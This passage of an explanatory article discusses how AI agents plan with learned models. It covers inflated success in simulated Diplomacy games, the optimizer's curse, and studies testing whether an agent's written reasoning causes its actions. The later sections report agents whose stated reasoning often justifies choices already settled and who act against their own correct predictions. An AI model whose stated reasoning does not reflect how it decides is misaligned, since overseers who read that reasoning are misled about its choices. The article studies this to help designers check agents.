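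Errors like these can make a plan look much better than it is. The researchers had DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, choose orders from 500 starting positions. They counted a game as a success if DipNet had at least as many supply centres after ten rounds as it started with. Under the real rules, DipNet succeeded in 65 percent of games. In games simulated by Qwen3-8B, which imagined the opponents, it succeeded in 82.8 percent. But when the researchers replayed DipNet's orders from those simulated games in the real game, only 42.2 percent succeeded. With GPT-6-Sol as the simulator, the success rate was 83.6 percent in simulation and 39.8 percent in the real game.

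Part of the drop occurs because the replayed orders couldn't respond to what the real opponents did. Even when the model was given the opponents' orders throughout the imagined games, only 50.6 percent of the plans succeeded in replay. With those orders supplied, the agent succeeded in 55.6 percent of the imagined games, so its inflated success without them came from imagined opponents who were easier to beat than the real ones.

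### Why the best-looking option disappoints

In another experiment, the agent considered several sets of orders at each movement round. A model trained on 320,000 cases predicted the next board for each set, and the agent chose the one whose predicted board gave it the most supply centres. When the model's input included the opponents' orders, more candidates helped, and with ten the agent did almost as well as if it had used the real rules. Choosing among candidates barely helped when the input included only the agent's own orders. As the number of candidates increased, the *predicted* gain from the chosen set kept rising, but the actual gain didn't.

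An agent can overrate the option it chooses even if its predictions are right on average. Suppose all the options are equally good, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. With one option, the average error is zero. With two, the agent picks an estimate that is too high unless both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, so it overrates its choice by an average of ¾ − ¼ = 0.5. With ten, at least one estimate is almost always too high, and the agent overrates its choice by an average of 0.998.

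Errors that follow a bell curve can be larger than this. If they are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, two of them differ by about 1.13σ on average. The higher estimate exceeds the average of the two by half this difference, so the agent overrates its choice by about 0.56σ on average. This rises to 1.54σ with ten options and just over 2σ with 32, the most that Ni and colleagues tried.

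Comparing is still worthwhile if the options really differ by enough. Let their true payoffs also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of τ. The best-looking of ten options then has an estimate about 1.54 · √(τ² + σ²) above the average, but on average only a fraction

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

of that advantage is real. If τ and σ are both 1, the agent expects to gain 2.18 and actually gains 1.09. If τ is only 0.2, it expects 1.57 and gains 0.06. In the second case, comparing ten options is hardly better than picking one at random, though the agent's own predictions suggest a large improvement.

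A designer who can estimate τ and σ can correct for this by multiplying each option's predicted advantage by the fraction. This keeps the options in the same order but lets the agent compare them with an alternative whose payoff it knows. In the example where τ and σ are both 1, the agent should prefer a certain gain of 1.5 to the option with a predicted gain of 2.18, because the corrected gain is about 1.09.

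This correction assumes that the errors are equally large for every option. If some estimates are less reliable, the agent is more likely to choose one of those options by mistake. The MuZero variant that tried each Sokoban action once had this problem. The correction also can't fix errors that all the options share. If the model always simulates opponents as weaker than they are, the agent will overrate every plan, even if it considers only one.

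### Learning from imagined games

A model that is unreliable for choosing individual moves can still be useful in training. Ni and colleagues had DipNet play games inside the 320,000-case model, which simulated the opponents, and kept the games in which DipNet appeared to succeed. They then trained a small language model to copy DipNet's orders and compared it with models trained on games played under the real rules, testing each from the same 200 starting positions.

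| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real games | 47.5% |
| 1,000 imagined games | 43.0% |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined games | 53.5% |
| 2,000 real games | 54.0% |
| 2,000 imagined games | 47.5% |
| 1,000 real games, starting from the model trained to predict boards | 59.5% |

Adding imagined games to real ones helped nearly as much as adding more real games. A model that had first learned to predict boards from 320,000 cases did even better and almost matched DipNet, which succeeded in 61 percent of games. With only 200 test games, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

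Imagined games can be less accurate when they are used for training than when they are used for planning. DipNet chose the orders, so the learner copied a competent player even when the model was wrong about how the opponents would respond. The imagined boards only had to resemble ones that occur in real games. An agent that uses the same model to compare two moves needs it to predict the difference between their results correctly.

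### Does the written comparison drive the action?

Suppose an agent writes that going left leads to a hole and going right leads to the goal, and then goes right. The written comparison may have caused the choice, or the choice may already have been determined before the agent wrote it. In the second case, the text had no effect on the action, like the payoffs on the robot's unconnected screen. To test this, researchers change or remove the text and see whether the action changes. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes this as an intervention in Pearl's sense. Its method replaces the agent's reasoning with fixed text but keeps the images, instructions and model the same, so any change in the decision must come from the text.

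Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested agents that had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. Occasional messages announced that a file's lock had been switched without saying whether the file was now locked, but the agent could always work this out from earlier messages. When Qwen3-8B acted without writing any reasoning, 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it reasoned before each action, the figure was 1.4 to 2.3 percent, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning it could still see.

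The content of the reasoning mattered, since a row of dots of the same length didn't give the same benefit. When the researchers gave the agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the agent acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it. An accurate table of which files were locked didn't reproduce the benefit either, which again shows that an agent can have correct information and fail to use it.

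The agent used this reasoning to work out which files were locked, though, and didn't have to compare the payoffs of different actions. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) comes closer, with 400 pairs of actions from a text-based household game. Its agent chose the better action in 86.5 percent of pairs when it wrote out its reasons, and in 80.75 percent when it chose directly. So the reasons helped, but the agent made most of the right choices without them. The researchers also gave the model a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. It followed that argument 81.75 percent of the time before training and 28.25 percent after.

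That improvement has a drawback for anyone who reads an agent's reasoning to understand its choices. A trained agent that resists bad arguments inserted by someone else may also rely less on the arguments it writes itself. The result doesn't show whether the lower figure comes from resistance to bad arguments or from less reliance on the agent's own reasoning.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested an agent using the model gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world with walls, a key and a locked door. They gave the agent part of the reasoning from a different situation, in which it had chosen a different move, and then made it choose at once. It gave the move from the other situation a probability of 60 to 67 percent, and the move it had originally made in its own situation only 13 to 17 percent. They also tried adding a single sentence claiming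 that the agent's second-favourite move was correct. If the agent had given its eventual move a probability below 70 percent, the sentence changed its preference every time. At 95 percent or above, it still did so in 62.5 percent of cases.

The agent's preference usually settled long before the agent finished writing. The researchers stopped it at many points, made it choose, and noted when its choice stopped changing. In the median case, this happened about halfway through the reasoning. When the text stated a clear choice, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, typically about 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier. Much of the later argument may therefore have justified a choice the agent had already made. The earlier text could still have mattered, because the agent's preference changed an average of six times before it settled.

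The agent could also predict a bad result and ignore the prediction. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which it walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Leela did something similar with the sacrifices it rejected.

Editing the text can overstate how much the agent depends on it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared two tests on puzzles that required looking up a chain of made-up facts. In one, they changed a written step and let the model continue. In the other, they left the text unchanged and used activation patching, as in the tests on Leela, to copy in internal values from a run in which the step had a different result. For each change, they knew what the new answer should be if the model relied on that step.

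With Qwen3-4B, changing the text produced the expected answer in 88.2 percent of cases, and changing the internal numbers did so in 76.9 percent. On matched items, the text test scored 11.4 points higher. A model can reread an altered step and work from it, even if it would otherwise have reached its answer another way. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its stated steps, giving the expected answer in 54.8 percent of cases on the internal test. Its rate fell from 68.4 percent on two-step puzzles to 29.7 percent on six-step ones, while Qwen3-4B's hardly changed. These puzzles have only one possible route to the answer, so the results may not apply to an agent weighing several actions.

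### Checks a designer can run

A designer can use similar experiments to check for the hand-labelled robot's three faults: payoffs that don't cause the action, payoffs that don't match what would happen, and a comparison that does no better than a fixed rule.

The designer can test whether the payoffs cause the action by changing one of them. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate result into a decision, so every edit has one correct effect. For example, a rubric may add up the scores for each part of a student's answer. The designer can likewise have her agent write a payoff for each option and then take the option with the highest payoff. Suppose it writes 6 for left and 4 for right. If she changes the 4 to an 8, the agent should go right, but if she changes it to a 5, the agent should still go left. An agent that goes right in both cases is responding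 to the edit without comparing the payoffs, and one that goes left in both cases is ignoring the payoffs.

She should make the change before the agent's preference has settled, and repeat it often enough to allow for random variation. If the agent responds correctly, she knows it *can* choose by these numbers, but it might still make its usual choices another way, as the comparison of the two tests on Qwen3-4B suggests.

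The designer can test whether the comparison is worth having by running the agent with and without it on the same tasks and comparing the total payoffs, with a deduction for time spent simulating. If the agent does just as well without the comparison, a simpler rule would be enough for those tasks. The comparison may still have helped during training. MuZero, for instance, could do without most of its search when tested only because it had learned from earlier searches.

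Neither of these checks would reliably reveal a false payoff for an action the agent never takes. For that, the designer has to execute the rejected options in a copy of the environment. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a related method to repair failed runs: it replaces one step, carries out the rest again, and looks for changes that turn failure into success. The designer should do this after successful runs too, because a success can still be much worse than what the agent could have achieved. Suppose she gets these results:

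| Option | Predicted payoff | Payoff in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 6 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

The agent's log contains only the first row, so it shows an error of 1. The copy shows that the agent could have received 8 from B, a regret of 3. For a fair comparison, everything the agent's choice can't affect must be the same in every run, including random events and, in a game like Diplomacy, the other players' secret orders. Over many decisions, this check can also reveal whether the agent overrates the options it chooses. If its errors average zero across all options but its estimates for the chosen ones are consistently too high, the agent is tending to choose options it has overestimated. No such copy exists for Polymarket or for a hospital, where the designer would need a randomised trial.

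Qian and colleagues tested whether agents needed the simulator by hiding it, and most did not. Their results don't show whether the agents ignored the simulator's predictions or used them badly. Someone could find out by showing the agents a false prediction, such as a hole where the ice is safe. If an agent walks there anyway, the prediction isn't affecting its choice. If it turns away, it is responding to predictions, and the designer should look at which options it simulates and how many turns it uses to simulate them.
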